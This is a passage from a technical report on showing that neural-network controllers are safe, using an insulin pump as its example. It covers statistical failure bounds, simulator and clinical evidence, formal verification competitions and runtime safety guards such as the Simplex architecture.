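Here $\varepsilon_i$ is a type of disturbance and $\omega_i$ is the share of time it is present. In an illustrative budget for the pump, ordinary sensor noise is always present and causes $5 \times 10^{-8}$ failures per hour. The wearer lies on the sensor 2% of the time, which distorts its readings and causes $10^{-6}$ failures per hour while it lasts. The total is $5 \times 10^{-8} + 0.02 \times 10^{-6} = 7 \times 10^{-8}$ failures per hour, just inside SIL 3.

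The proposal usefully separates the political question of how much risk is acceptable from the technical question of how much risk there is. Anyone with access to the system can repeat the test, and the developer can rerun it after an update without waiting for new hours of field use.

The evidence for it is thin, however. In an earlier comparison on aircraft networks of 300 neurons, RoMA's estimates came within 1% of exact calculations and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. Levy helped develop RoMA and took part in that comparison. The paper's main example is an automatic braking system with a target of $10^{-9}$ failures per hour. Levy and Perl describe the steps but report no measured failure rate for the system.

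An error of up to 1% is also far too large for such a target. In a normal distribution, a probability of $10^{-9}$ corresponds to a point about six standard deviations from the centre, while a sample of 1,000 scores typically reaches only about three. The curve may fit the sample well and still be wrong by a factor of a thousand at the far end, where the failures are. Levy and Perl acknowledge that some networks' scores do not follow a normal distribution even after rescaling, and that random sampling can miss a narrow region of catastrophic errors.

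The margin for sampling error causes trouble as well. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution but demands large samples. For the margin alone to be below $10^{-9}$ with 99% confidence, the number of inputs must be at least

$$n = \frac{\ln 100}{2 \times (10^{-9})^2} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{18}$$

At a million inputs a second, the testing required by Hoeffding's bound would take about 73,000 years. Counting failures directly and finding none would support the same claim with only about 4.6 billion inputs. Levy and Perl call Hoeffding's bound notoriously conservative, but they do not calculate this number.

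gRoMA starts only from inputs that the network already gets right, so its result leaves out the mistakes the network makes without any disturbance. The methods were also designed for networks that sort one input at a time into categories, while the pump's network outputs a dose that affects its own next reading. Developers could define a failure as a dose more than half a unit from a reference dose, but they would still miss a small bias that builds up overnight.

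The method looks more useful for modest claims. The same formula gives a minimum of 2.3 million inputs for showing that sensor noise causes a large dose error in fewer than 1 in 1,000 calculations, and an ordinary computer can easily handle that many. An assessor could accept the result as evidence of stability without treating it as a failure rate for the whole pump.

### Simulated patients

Insulin researchers have an unusually well-established simulator, a computer model of type 1 diabetes built by the Universities of Virginia and Padova with 300 virtual adults, adolescents and children. In 2008 the FDA accepted it as a substitute for animal tests of insulin controllers. A team can use it to support a request to begin human trials, but it does not replace those trials.

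If a computer can simulate an hour of one patient's life in a millisecond, it can simulate 30 million hours in a little over eight hours. Engineers can also simulate situations that would be unethical to arrange with a real patient, such as a sensor that reads 100 mg/dL too high all night, and can repeat a failure exactly to find its cause.

The result still depends on how accurately the simulator models the body. With 300 virtual patients, 30 million hours would mean more than 11 years of simulated life each, but no patient would ever respond to insulin in a way the model does not include. If engineers also trained the network in the same simulator, it may have learned to exploit the model's simplifications, so a test in a separately built simulator is more convincing. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 advises developers to assess how a simulator's inaccuracies affect their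 claims and to check simulated results against physical tests, which can also reveal problems such as hardware delays.

### A trial of a neural-network insulin controller

Kovatchev and colleagues at the University of Virginia trained a neural network to imitate the university's own MPC controller (*Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas*, 2024). Fifteen adults with type 1 diabetes used each controller for 20 hours in a hotel, in random order. This crossover design compares each person with themselves, so differences between people affect the results less.

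| Result | Neural network | MPC controller |
|---|---|---|
| Time with glucose in the target range | 86% | 87% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Serious adverse events | 0 | 0 |

Given identical inputs, the network and the MPC controller differed by an average of 0.031 units of insulin per hour, and the network needed about a sixth of the computation. This is good evidence that a network can reproduce a known controller closely enough to work in people, and the lower computing load is useful in a small pump. The MPC controller supplied a reference dose for every input, so the researchers always had a right answer to compare with the network's. A network trained by reinforcement learning has no such reference, so the result applies to it only partly.

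The trial was a pilot and too small to rule out a difference of a few percentage points in time in range. It is far weaker still on rare failures. Fifteen people for 20 hours make 300 hours on the network, so by the no-failure rule the absence of serious events shows only a rate below

$$\frac{3}{300} = 0.01 \text{ per hour}$$

or one in 100 hours. SIL 3 is 100,000 times stricter. An average difference of 0.031 units per hour does not help much here either, because an average hides how the differences are spread. Over 300 hours, a figure of that size could come from many tiny differences or almost entirely from one wrong dose of about nine units.

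Larger trials narrow the gap but do not close it. With 100 people for six months, the manufacturer would have about 438,000 hours and could show a rate below roughly $7 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour, which is within the range for SIL 1. Trials of that size are good for measuring time in range, common side effects and how people use the pump, including their mistakes. To support a stronger safety claim before sale, a manufacturer needs either evidence that does not depend on counting failures, such as a mathematical proof about the network, or a separate guard that makes the network's failures less dangerous. After sale, 10,000 wearers would produce as many hours as the six-month trial in under two days, which is a good reason to require that the pump record its doses and that someone examine the records.

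## Mathematical proof about a learned controller

Unlike a count of failure-free hours, a mathematical proof (called formal verification) can rule out a particular failure for every input in a stated range, including inputs that would turn up once in a century. The computation is now mostly manageable for a network as small as the pump's, but it is harder to choose a statement that would protect the wearer if proved true.

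### What a verifier proves

Write $f$ for the network, $X$ for a set of inputs and $Y$ for a set of acceptable outputs. A verifier is a program that tries to prove

$$f(x) \in Y \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

For the pump, $X$ could contain every history in which the newest glucose reading is between 40 and 70 mg/dL, and $Y$ every output that the pump would round to no insulin. The verifier proves the statement, finds a counterexample (an input in $X$ whose output is outside $Y$), or runs out of time without doing either. Engineers can confirm a counterexample by running it on a real pump.

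If the set $X$ allows the eleven older readings to take any value from 40 to 400, the verifier may return a history in which glucose falls from 400 to 60 in five minutes, which does not happen in the human body. Engineers can exclude such histories by requiring neighbouring readings to differ by at most, say, 25 mg/dL, but then the proof no longer covers a faulty sensor whose readings jump.

A proof of this kind covers one calculation by the network. It does not show that glucose stays above 54 mg/dL all night, because insulin from earlier doses can keep lowering glucose after the network has correctly stopped dosing. Proving that glucose stays above that level also requires a mathematical model of the body, because the claim is about the closed loop over time.

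### A network small enough to check by hand

Take two inputs, $g$ and $t$, each between −1 and 1, which could stand for scaled glucose and its trend. The network has two hidden units and computes

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(g+t) + \mathrm{ReLU}(g-t)$$

where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$ replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose that $y$ must never exceed 3.5.

The simplest method, interval bounds, carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network one operation at a time. The sum $g+t$ lies between −2 and 2, so the first unit outputs at most 2. The second unit does too, so $y$ is at most 4. That bound is too loose to prove the limit of 3.5, even though the true maximum of $y$ is 2. If both sums are positive, $t$ cancels and $y = 2g$, which is at most 2. If only one is positive, $y$ equals that sum, which is also at most 2.

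The interval method gets 4 because it treats each appearance of a variable as a separate variable, so $t$ can be 1 in the first unit and −1 in the second. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) calls this the dependency problem.

Splitting the inputs reduces the error enough for interval bounds alone to prove the limit of 3.5. If $t$ is between 0 and 1, then $g+t$ is at most 2 and $g-t$ is at most 1, so $y$ is at most 3. If $t$ is between −1 and 0, these two bounds swap, and $y$ is again at most 3. The two halves cover every input, so $y$ always stays below the limit.

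Proving a tighter limit takes more pieces. If each piece of $t$ has width $w$, the interval bound is $2 + w$, so a limit of 2.5 takes four pieces and a limit of 2.01 takes 200. The number of pieces grows much faster when there are many inputs. Cutting each of the pump's 24 inputs in half gives $2^{24}$, or about 17 million, boxes to check. Cutting each into quarters gives about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$, which would take nearly nine years to check at a million boxes a second.

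Better bounds avoid much of this splitting. When $z$ lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, a straight line gives an upper bound on the unit's output:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}$$

In the tiny network both sums range from −2 to 2, so each unit outputs at most $z/2 + 1$. Adding the two bounds gives

$$y \le \frac{g+t}{2} + 1 + \frac{g-t}{2} + 1 = g + 2 \le 3$$

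The two occurrences of $t$ cancel, so the bound is 3 without splitting. Splitting $t$ at zero lowers it to about 2.67. The leading verifiers combine such linear bounds with splitting, and split further only where the bound is still too loose.

They can also split on whether each hidden unit is on or off. The tiny network then has four cases, and checking them gives the exact maximum of 2. The pump's 64 hidden units again give too many combinations to check. Levy and Perl point out that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids explosive growth in running time on the hardest examples. Many practical examples are much easier because most units stay either on or off for every input in the set.

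### ACAS Xu, 2017 and 2026

The field's best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that advises an aircraft when and which way to turn. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues verified neural networks that issue this advice. Each of the 45 networks has 300 hidden units, five inputs describing the aircraft's situation and five outputs that score the possible advisories. The researchers wrote ten properties, each limiting what a network may output in a stated range of situations.

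*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original run times ranged from seconds to days and that some checks never finished. The work was still a breakthrough, because it gave exact answers about networks meant for a real task. Later work by the same group checked four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, 186 checks in total.

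In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 properties, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47. The limit was 116 seconds per check, and the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, took about two seconds on many of them. Faster hardware explains some of the improvement, but better bounds also matter a great deal. A newer set of 50 problems tests whether ACAS Xu networks are monotonic, meaning that an output never moves the wrong way when an input rises. Four tools found counterexamples to all 50, so a network can evidently perform well and still lack properties that an engineer might take for granted.

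Engineers outside research groups can now run these checks. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* is a worked example for users of the company's MATLAB software.

### Larger networks

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that the 2025 edition had 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. The annual competition grew in 2026, when 11 teams entered 13 tools. α,β-CROWN won in both years. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), producing 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

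| Problem set, 2026 | Parameters per network | Inputs | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a small aircraft controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Image recognition with transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Image recognition, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
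| Image recognition, VGGNet-16 | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |

According to Levy and Perl, exact methods can handle at most a few thousand hidden units. The VGGNet-16 result involves a far larger network, but the properties it covers allow only small changes to the pixels of one image, so most hidden units never switch between active and inactive. The smaller transformers are harder to verify because they contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. A property that covers a controller's whole operating range can be hard to prove even for a small network. For very large networks, statistical bounds may be the only option.

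The sentence classifiers are the closest match to the pump's network, which is about half their size. They have 128 hidden units and 30 inputs, and the two best tools solved each problem within 20 seconds. The pump's input sets would be much wider, so some properties would take longer, but most questions about a single dose should be answerable within minutes or hours.

Verifiers can give wrong answers. The organisers counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, and one from the winner as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. On the transformer problems, a tool that came tenth overall reported proofs for all 200, 77 more than the winner. It may be better at this type of network, or some of its proofs may be false. The designers had removed most of the problems with known counterexamples and warn that the set may therefore not expose false proofs.

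An assessor can reduce this risk by asking for results from two tools that different teams built. A better solution would be for the verifier to output its proof so that a much simpler program could check every step. The competition's organisers want to require this eventually. A checkable proof would also make it less important who or what wrote the verifier, which is useful now that AI writes some of them. Vibecheck, the 2026 runner-up, solved 3,108 problems without a recorded error, and its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code.

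### Reachable sets

To prove something about the closed loop, a verifier needs the network and a model of what it controls. Reachability analysis follows a whole set of situations forward in time:

1. Start with a set of possible states, such as glucose between 100 and 140 mg/dL with up to one unit of insulin still active.
2. Calculate a set that contains every dose the network could give in those states.
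3. Use the model to calculate a set that contains every state five minutes later.
4. Check that this set contains no dangerous state, then repeat from step 2.

Covering an eight-hour night takes 96 rounds. If a later set lies inside the starting set, the proof covers all future time, because the verifier has already checked everything that can follow.

Each calculated set is usually somewhat larger than the true one, and the excess can build up. Let $e$ be the distance of the vessel's pressure from its target. Suppose the controller outputs $u = -e/2$ and the pressure responds so that the next distance is $e + u$. The true distance halves at each step. With interval bounds, if $e$ is between −1 and 1, then $u$ is between −0.5 and 0.5, and their sum appears to lie between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps the calculated limit is

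$$1.5^{10} \approx 58$$

while the true distance is below 0.001. The controller is perfectly stable, but the method makes it look as if the pressure could run away. This is the dependency problem again, since $u$ depends on $e$ and the intervals ignore this. Tools such as CORA and NNV use set descriptions that keep track of such relationships, at the cost of more computation.

### Lyapunov and barrier functions

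A different approach avoids following the system step by step. A Lyapunov function $V$ assigns a number to every state, rather like the height of a ball in a bowl. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step:

$$V(0) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \ \text{ and } \ V(x_{\text{next}}) < V(x) \quad \text{for } x \neq 0$$

These conditions cover only one step, but if a verifier proves them throughout a region, every state in the largest set $V(x) \le c$ that fits inside the region moves to the target over future steps. For the pressure example, $V = e^2$ works, because halving $e$ reduces $V$ to a quarter.

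Stability is more useful to prove for the pressure vessel than for the pump. Glucose never settles for long because the wearer keeps eating, and the wearer mainly needs it to stay at safe levels. A barrier function $h$ expresses this requirement. It is negative in every dangerous state and zero or above in every starting state, and it can never go from zero or above to below zero in one step.

A deliberately crude model of the body gives an example. Suppose each unit of insulin eventually lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL and nothing else lowers it. Let $G$ be glucose and $I$ the insulin that is still active, and define

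$$h = G - 40I - 70$$

Here $h$ is how far glucose would remain above 70 after all the active insulin had worked. As insulin acts, $G$ and $40I$ fall by the same amount, so $h$ stays the same. Food raises $h$, and only a new dose $u$ lowers it, by $40u$. So the verifier has to prove that the network never gives more than $h/40$ units. With glucose at 150 and one unit active, $h$ is 40 and the largest safe dose is one unit. This reduces a claim about the whole night to a claim about single doses, which the tools handle well. A guard could also check the same condition before each dose while the pump runs.

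Attempting this proof would expose a weakness in the invented pump. Its network receives only the last hour of doses, but insulin keeps working for several hours. The network could therefore receive identical inputs for two wearers with quite different amounts of active insulin. The engineers would have to either add an estimate of the insulin remaining from earlier doses as an input or prove the condition for the largest possible amount. The second option would make the network very cautious.

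The competition includes both types of certificate. In one set of problems, tools must determine whether a Lyapunov function holds for a learned controller of a two-dimensional model of a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors. Two tools solved all 80 problems, within time limits that averaged under half a minute. Kaulen and colleagues report that a new method in α,β-CROWN had already cut the running time for Lyapunov problems by more than half in 2025. A second set covers safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables, over the entire range of states. Three tools solved all 12 problems, proving six certificates and finding counterexamples to the other six.

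### Training the controller and certificate together

Finding a suitable $V$ or $h$ by hand is difficult for a neural network, so researchers train a second network to act as the certificate. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, describe a cycle of training and searching for counterexamples:

1. Estimate the system's equations from recorded data.
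2. Train the controller and Lyapunov function to satisfy the conditions at thousands of sample states.
3. Search for states that break the conditions, add any to the training data and train again.
4. When the search finds nothing, ask a verifier to prove the conditions for every state in the region.
5. If the proof fails, take samples from the small box where it failed and return to training.

The search in step 3 proves nothing, but it is fast, and it lets the slow verifier run only on controllers that are likely to pass. The verifier has trouble very close to the target, where $V$ and its rate of change both approach zero and even tight bounds contain zero. Hu and colleagues therefore leave out a small ball around the target and analyse it separately with a simpler approximation of the system. That analysis needs a limit on how strongly the system curves. They estimate this limit from many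 samples, so the step is not fully rigorous, although a guaranteed bound could replace the estimate.

They applied the cycle to two simulated systems with three state variables each. One is the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos. The other holds an iron ball in the air with an electromagnet, and the proof covers gaps within about a fifth of the target. Each controller and each Lyapunov function was a network with 80 hidden units. For the magnet, the controller's last step limits its output, so the voltage stays within range without a separate proof.

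Harapanahalli and colleagues handled ten state variables by making the proof part of the training. Their certificate shows contraction, which means any two paths of the system move closer together over time, so the aircraft returns to its planned path after a disturbance. At each training step, the software calculates guaranteed bounds over a whole region and adjusts both networks to improve those bounds. When the error reaches zero, the certificate is proved and needs no separate check.

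The controller flies a simulated quadrotor at tilts of up to 22.5 degrees and, like the pump's, has two hidden layers of 32 units. Checking the bounds directly would involve $2^{100}$ combinations, more than $10^{30}$. An older mathematical result reduces these to $2^{10}$, or 1,024, which a graphics processor can check in parallel. Training took 644 seconds in total on a desktop computer.

The guarantee applies only while the aircraft and the paths being compared stay inside the certified region. In simulations, some paths left the region and came back, but the certificate did not guarantee their return. Harapanahalli and colleagues leave this problem, and limits on motor commands, to future work. An insulin pump's manufacturer would need to solve both, since a wearer's glucose can leave almost any region after a large meal and a pump cannot remove insulin.

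### If the model is wrong

A closed-loop proof depends on its model of the body, just as a simulator test does. The barrier example assumes that one unit lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL. If exercise raises this to 80, the dose of one unit that looked safe at 150 would take glucose to

$$150 - 80 \times (1 + 1) = -10 \text{ mg/dL}$$

A glucose level cannot be negative, but the result means that the wearer would be in serious danger long before all the insulin had acted.

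The best reply is to prove the property for a whole range of models. Hu and colleagues do this for recordings with noise below a known limit. They derive conditions under which one controller is stable for every set of equations that could have produced the recordings. The pump's manufacturer could similarly prove its property for every insulin response from 20 to 80 mg/dL per unit. This would make dosing more cautious. With glucose at 150 mg/dL and no active insulin, the largest safe dose would fall from two units to one, and the wearer may spend more time with high glucose.

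Hu and colleagues still assume that engineers know which mathematical terms can appear in the equations. This is reasonable for a magnet, but much less so for a human body, which is affected by illness, poor sleep and sudden exercise. Only clinical data, not a proof, can establish that the assumed range is wide enough. An assessor should treat the proof and the data as supporting different steps of the argument, and ask how often real wearers fell outside that range.

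### Missing properties

A network that never gives insulin would pass every proof about low glucose, but it would kill its wearer, because people with type 1 diabetes need insulin to live. The manufacturer therefore also has to prove a minimum dose, such as at least half a unit when glucose has been above 250 for an hour and little insulin is active.

Nobody can prove that a list of properties is complete. The most practical approach is to derive the list from the hazard analysis, as developers do with test scenarios, and to add a property whenever a trial or incident reveals a gap. *Science of Safe AI* notes that formal verification often cannot deal with properties that depend on meaning, because they typically have no mathematical form. "Do not alarm the wearer unnecessarily" is an example. Such requirements need trials with people, even when there is a proof about dosing.

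### Inputs that are hard to describe

The pump's inputs are numbers with known ranges, so writing down $X$ is fairly easy, but $X$ must account for the sensor's error. If readings can be up to 15% too high, a true glucose of 70 may appear as 80.5. To guarantee no insulin below a true value of 70, the manufacturer has to prove that the network gives none at any reading up to 80.5. As a result, some wearers whose true glucose is 80 will go without insulin for a while.

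Controllers that use camera images are much harder to verify, because no one can write a formula that describes every image of a wet runway. Researchers often verify robustness to small changes in individual pixels instead, but *Science of Safe AI* points out that disturbances in practice come from rain, fog or changes to the scene.

One approach is to train another network to generate the images. A set of competition problems does this for a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway by camera. The generator turns the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers describing the surroundings into an image, which it passes to the controller. The verifier treats the pair as one network with only four inputs, and nine tools solved all 60 problems. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it does not apply to snow if the generator was never trained to produce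 snow. For now, learned controllers with a few numerical inputs are much better candidates for proof than those that use cameras.

### Rounding on the device

Many verifiers model exact arithmetic, but the pump's processor rounds after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. A new compiler can therefore change a dose by reordering the operations.

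Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that broke a limit on the inputs or outputs by a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required inputs to meet their limits exactly and recalculated each output with one fixed version of the software. They still accepted differences of up to 0.0001 in the output, but did not use such borderline cases to mark another tool's proof as wrong. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that when a result is extremely close to a limit, the answer always depends on the software that runs the network.

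A manufacturer can avoid those cases by proving slightly more than it needs. With dose steps of 0.05 units, the pump rounds any output below 0.025 to zero. If engineers can show that the pump's calculation never differs from the verified one by more than 0.001, they need to prove that the verified output stays below 0.024. To establish the 0.001 limit, they must bound the rounding error of each operation, since a comparison on test inputs could miss the worst case. Some verifiers include rounding in their bounds. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, does so when it runs on an ordinary processor.

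The margin has to be larger if the manufacturer compresses the weights. Storing each weight in one byte instead of four would reduce the pump's weights from about 7.6 kilobytes to 1.9, but would change every one of them. It is then better to verify the compressed network itself, though this can be difficult. On a set of traffic-sign networks that store most weights as +1 or −1, the winner found 36 counterexamples among 45 problems but proved no properties.

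### What carries over to new weights

After retraining, a proof about the old weights no longer applies, and the count of failure-free hours also starts again from zero. But repeating the proof may take minutes, compared with months to accumulate the hours again. For a manufacturer that retrains every year, this is probably the strongest practical argument for formal verification.

Engineers can reuse much of the earlier work. The properties, input ranges and model of the body stay the same unless the sensor or the intended wearers change. Old counterexamples make good first tests, because a network that fails one can be rejected without further checking. The verifier can start from the splits that worked last time. For a closed-loop proof, engineers can first try the old barrier function with the new controller, and retrain the function only if the verifier finds a problem.

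Sometimes the proof itself can carry over. In the tiny network, each hidden unit's output has a weight of 1 in the final sum. Suppose these two weights can take any value from 0 to $v$. After the split, the bound becomes $3v$, and the limit of 3.5 holds as long as

$$3v \le 3.5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad v \le 1.16$$

If retraining changes only these two weights and leaves both between 0 and 1.16 (rounded down), the old proof still applies. The NNV tool can verify networks under such weight changes. The method might suit a pump that adapts to its wearer, because the manufacturer could verify a range of weights before sale and have the firmware keep the weights within it. The range would probably have to be narrow, since small changes to 1,889 weights can add up to a large change in dose.

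Engineers can also prove that the old and new networks' outputs never differ by more than a set amount. If the old network's output is always at least 0.1 units below a limit, and the new output is never more than 0.05 units higher, the new output stays below the limit too. Engineers can state this comparison directly in VNN-LIB 2.0, the competition's new format for writing properties, because it allows one property to refer to several networks. The comparison works best for small updates. After a full retraining, the outputs will usually differ too much for some inputs, and it is simpler to run every proof again.

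A manufacturer could require these proofs in its predetermined change control plan, with the properties and input ranges fixed before retraining begins. If it could narrow the input range until the proof succeeded, the new weights would pass even though the wearer had less protection than before. The plan should also specify what happens when the verifier runs out of time. Treating this as a failure is the safe choice, although it will occasionally reject a good network.

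## Fixed software guards around a learned controller

A guard is simple, separately verified software that checks each command from the learned controller just before the device carries it out. It passes a safe command, limits one that goes too far, or hands over to a plain backup controller. After each retraining, a manufacturer has to repeat most of its proofs about the network. A guard avoids some of that work because its code does not depend on the network's weights, so proofs about the guard stay valid when the weights change.

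### From Simplex to a runtime assurance standard

Most current guards descend from the Simplex architecture. Its original purposes were to test new controllers on safety-critical equipment and to update control software while it was running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

Lui Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the principle with sorting. Suppose engineers have a fast program that is too complex to verify and a slow one they have proved correct. They let the fast program rearrange a list but prevent it from adding, deleting or changing entries. A simple check then determines whether the list is in order. If the list is out of order or late, the slow program sorts it instead. The final list is always correct, even if a person does the fast sorting.

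A dose is harder to check than a sorted list, because nobody can immediately tell whether 0.8 units is the best choice. Simplex therefore tests only whether the backup controller could still keep the system safe after the command. The guard rejects the command if the backup might be unable to do so, and otherwise allows it. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is complex and specific to that aircraft, while its backup uses control laws from the 747 that have more than 25 years of service. The normal controller should keep the aircraft in conditions that the backup can handle.

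Aviation has a standard for such designs, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which revises a 2017 edition and is mainly for drones. It describes runtime assurance, which protects the system during operation and can replace or supplement evidence from the design stage. The guard has an input manager that checks incoming data, a safety monitor that decides when to intervene, one or more recovery functions, and a switch. Designers must develop all of these to the level of assurance that a safety assessment requires, but the function the guard supervises can be a neural network without design-stage evidence.

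The standard has an outer boundary that the system must never cross and an inner one at which the guard intervenes. The gap between them must allow for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. If pressure in the plant's vessel can rise by 0.2 bar per second, the guard takes 0.1 seconds to detect a crossing, and the vent valve takes 0.5 seconds to open, the inner boundary must be at least 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 bar below the outer one.

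ASTM also requires designers to calculate where the guard works at all:

$$D_{\text{guard}} = \Big(\bigcup_i D_{\text{recovery},i}\Big) \cap \Big(\bigcup_j D_{\text{monitor},j}\Big)$$

The guard covers only conditions that some monitor can detect and some recovery function can handle. Designers must make sure that the system is not used outside those conditions. For example, a guard that detects dangerously low glucose does not cover that condition if its only recovery function is to stop insulin, because by then it is too late for that to work.

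The standard's main example is a system on US Air Force F-16s that prevents collisions with the ground. The unverified component is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious. An autopilot takes over when impact is imminent and returns control once the aircraft is clear.

In industry, the closest case with operating data is the ENEOS Materials plant, where a learned controller has operated within rule-based limits for more than four years. The plant's record shows that this arrangement is practical. Public accounts do not seem to report how often the limits have overridden the model, so the record does not show how much of the safety comes from them.

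### When the guard must intervene

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, state the condition exactly. Let $s$ be the system's state, $a$ a command, $f(s,a)$ the next state, $\beta(s)$ the backup's command and $U$ the set of unsafe states. The recoverable region $R$ is the largest set that contains no unsafe state and that the system never leaves under the backup:

$$s \in R \;\Rightarrow\; f(s, \beta(s)) \in R, \qquad R \cap U = \emptyset$$

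The guard must intervene whenever $f(s,a)$ would be outside $R$. The simulated rover shows why this has to happen early. At its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, with a maximum deceleration of 1.6 metres per second squared, the rover needs $0.8^2/(2 \times 1.6)$ = 0.2 metres to stop. A guard that waited until the rover was 0.1 metres from an obstacle at that speed could not prevent a collision.

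For the pump, the simplest backup is to give no insulin. A state is recoverable if the insulin already in the body cannot take glucose below a chosen floor. With glucose $G$, floor $G_{\min}$, active insulin $I$ and a fall of $S$ mg/dL per unit, the largest dose the guard can allow is

$$u_{\max} = \frac{G - G_{\min}}{S} - I$$

or zero if the result is negative. Suppose glucose is 110 mg/dL, the floor is 70, one unit lowers glucose by 30, and one unit is already active. Then

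$$u_{\max} = \frac{110 - 70}{30} - 1 = 0.33 \text{ units}$$

The network outputs a dose of 0.8 units, and the guard cuts it to 0.33. The full dose would have lowered glucose to 110 − 30 × 1.8 = 56, and stopping insulin afterward would not have prevented that. These numbers are illustrative, not dosing advice.

Rounding in the firmware could break the guarantee. The pump delivers insulin in steps of 0.05 units, so the firmware has to round the limit down to 0.30. If it rounded to the nearest step, the pump would deliver 0.35 and glucose would end at 69.5, just below the floor.

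Like a closed-loop proof, the result depends on an assumption about the wearer, here the figure of 30. If exercise raises the true figure to 45, the unit already active would take glucose to 65 on its own. A guard set to 45 would be too late unless it had used that figure when the pump gave the earlier dose.

### Comparing guard designs

**Hard limits** are the simplest design. The pump might refuse any single dose above 0.5 units, which takes one comparison. But twelve doses of 0.5 units in an hour add up to six units, enough to lower glucose by 180 mg/dL in the example. A limit on the hourly total would help, but because it does not depend on glucose, it would still be too loose when glucose is low and could be too tight after a large meal.

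A switching guard replaces an unsafe command with the backup's command. In the example, it would give no insulin instead of 0.30 units. It also needs a rule for returning control to the network. If it returns control as soon as the network's command looks safe, the two controllers may alternate every few seconds, which engineers call chattering. In Phan and colleagues' simulated insulin system, the guard returns control only if a simulation shows that it will not have to intervene again soon.

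A barrier-function filter makes the smallest correction that keeps a command safe. It uses a barrier function $h$, the kind of safety certificate described in the section on proof, and solves

$$\min_u \; \|u - u_{\text{requested}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x_{\text{next}}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(x)$$

where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. For the pump, $h = G - 30I - 70$, which is 10 in the example, and a dose $u$ lowers it by $30u$. The condition becomes $u \le 10\gamma/30$. With $\gamma = 1$ the filter allows the same 0.33 units as before. With $\gamma = 0.5$ it allows only 0.17, because each dose may use up at most half of the remaining margin. The wearer gets a gradual reduction instead of a sudden stop. For a single dose the filter needs no optimisation software, but a spacecraft with thrusters in three directions does, since there are many ways to correct a command.

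*Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) compared switching guards with barrier filters in a simulation. An aggressive controller ignored the speed limits while steering a spacecraft towards another from almost 10 kilometres away. The researchers tested two versions of each guard. One used a formula for the safe states, worked out in advance, while the other repeatedly predicted what would happen if a backup controller took over. All four guards kept the spacecraft within its limits.

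Prediction slowed the guards the most. Replacing the formula-based guard's switch with a barrier filter made the guard 3.25 times slower, while adding prediction to the switch made it more than 11 times slower. The predictive switch also chattered, while both barrier filters corrected commands smoothly. But finding the formula can be very hard, and *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) calls this the key challenge for guards that need one. In the same work, a simple predictive switch broke its limit because it had no buffer.

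Control that is smooth in simulation may not be smooth on real hardware. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) points out that small fluctuations near the boundary can repeatedly turn a barrier filter's correction on and off. The filter's optimisation may also have no solution when the actuator has reached its limit, or may not finish in time.

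**Certificates monitored at run time** are useful when a full proof takes too long. The monitor checks the certificate only for states that the system could reach soon. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, tested this on a simulated satellite, with neural-network barrier functions as the certificates. A conventional verifier proved two small certificates in about 50 and 250 seconds, but had no answer after two hours for one with eight layers of 16 units. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per check on average, and the satellite's control interval was 100 milliseconds.

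The number of violations the monitor found depended heavily on how far it looked ahead. For an incorrect certificate with 16 layers, it found violations in 5 of 323 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead, and in 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. A violation means that the proof fails somewhere the satellite might go, but the satellite might still have stayed in the safe region, so some of these warnings could lead to unnecessary interventions. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that near the boundary, checks take longer and a backup may not react in time. Their guarantee requires every check to finish on schedule, and an average check time of 16 milliseconds does not show that every check does.

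| Guard | Measured computing cost | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | One comparison | Depends on the number chosen and ignores the situation |
| Switch with a formula | 1.00 (baseline) in the docking test | Replaces the whole command |
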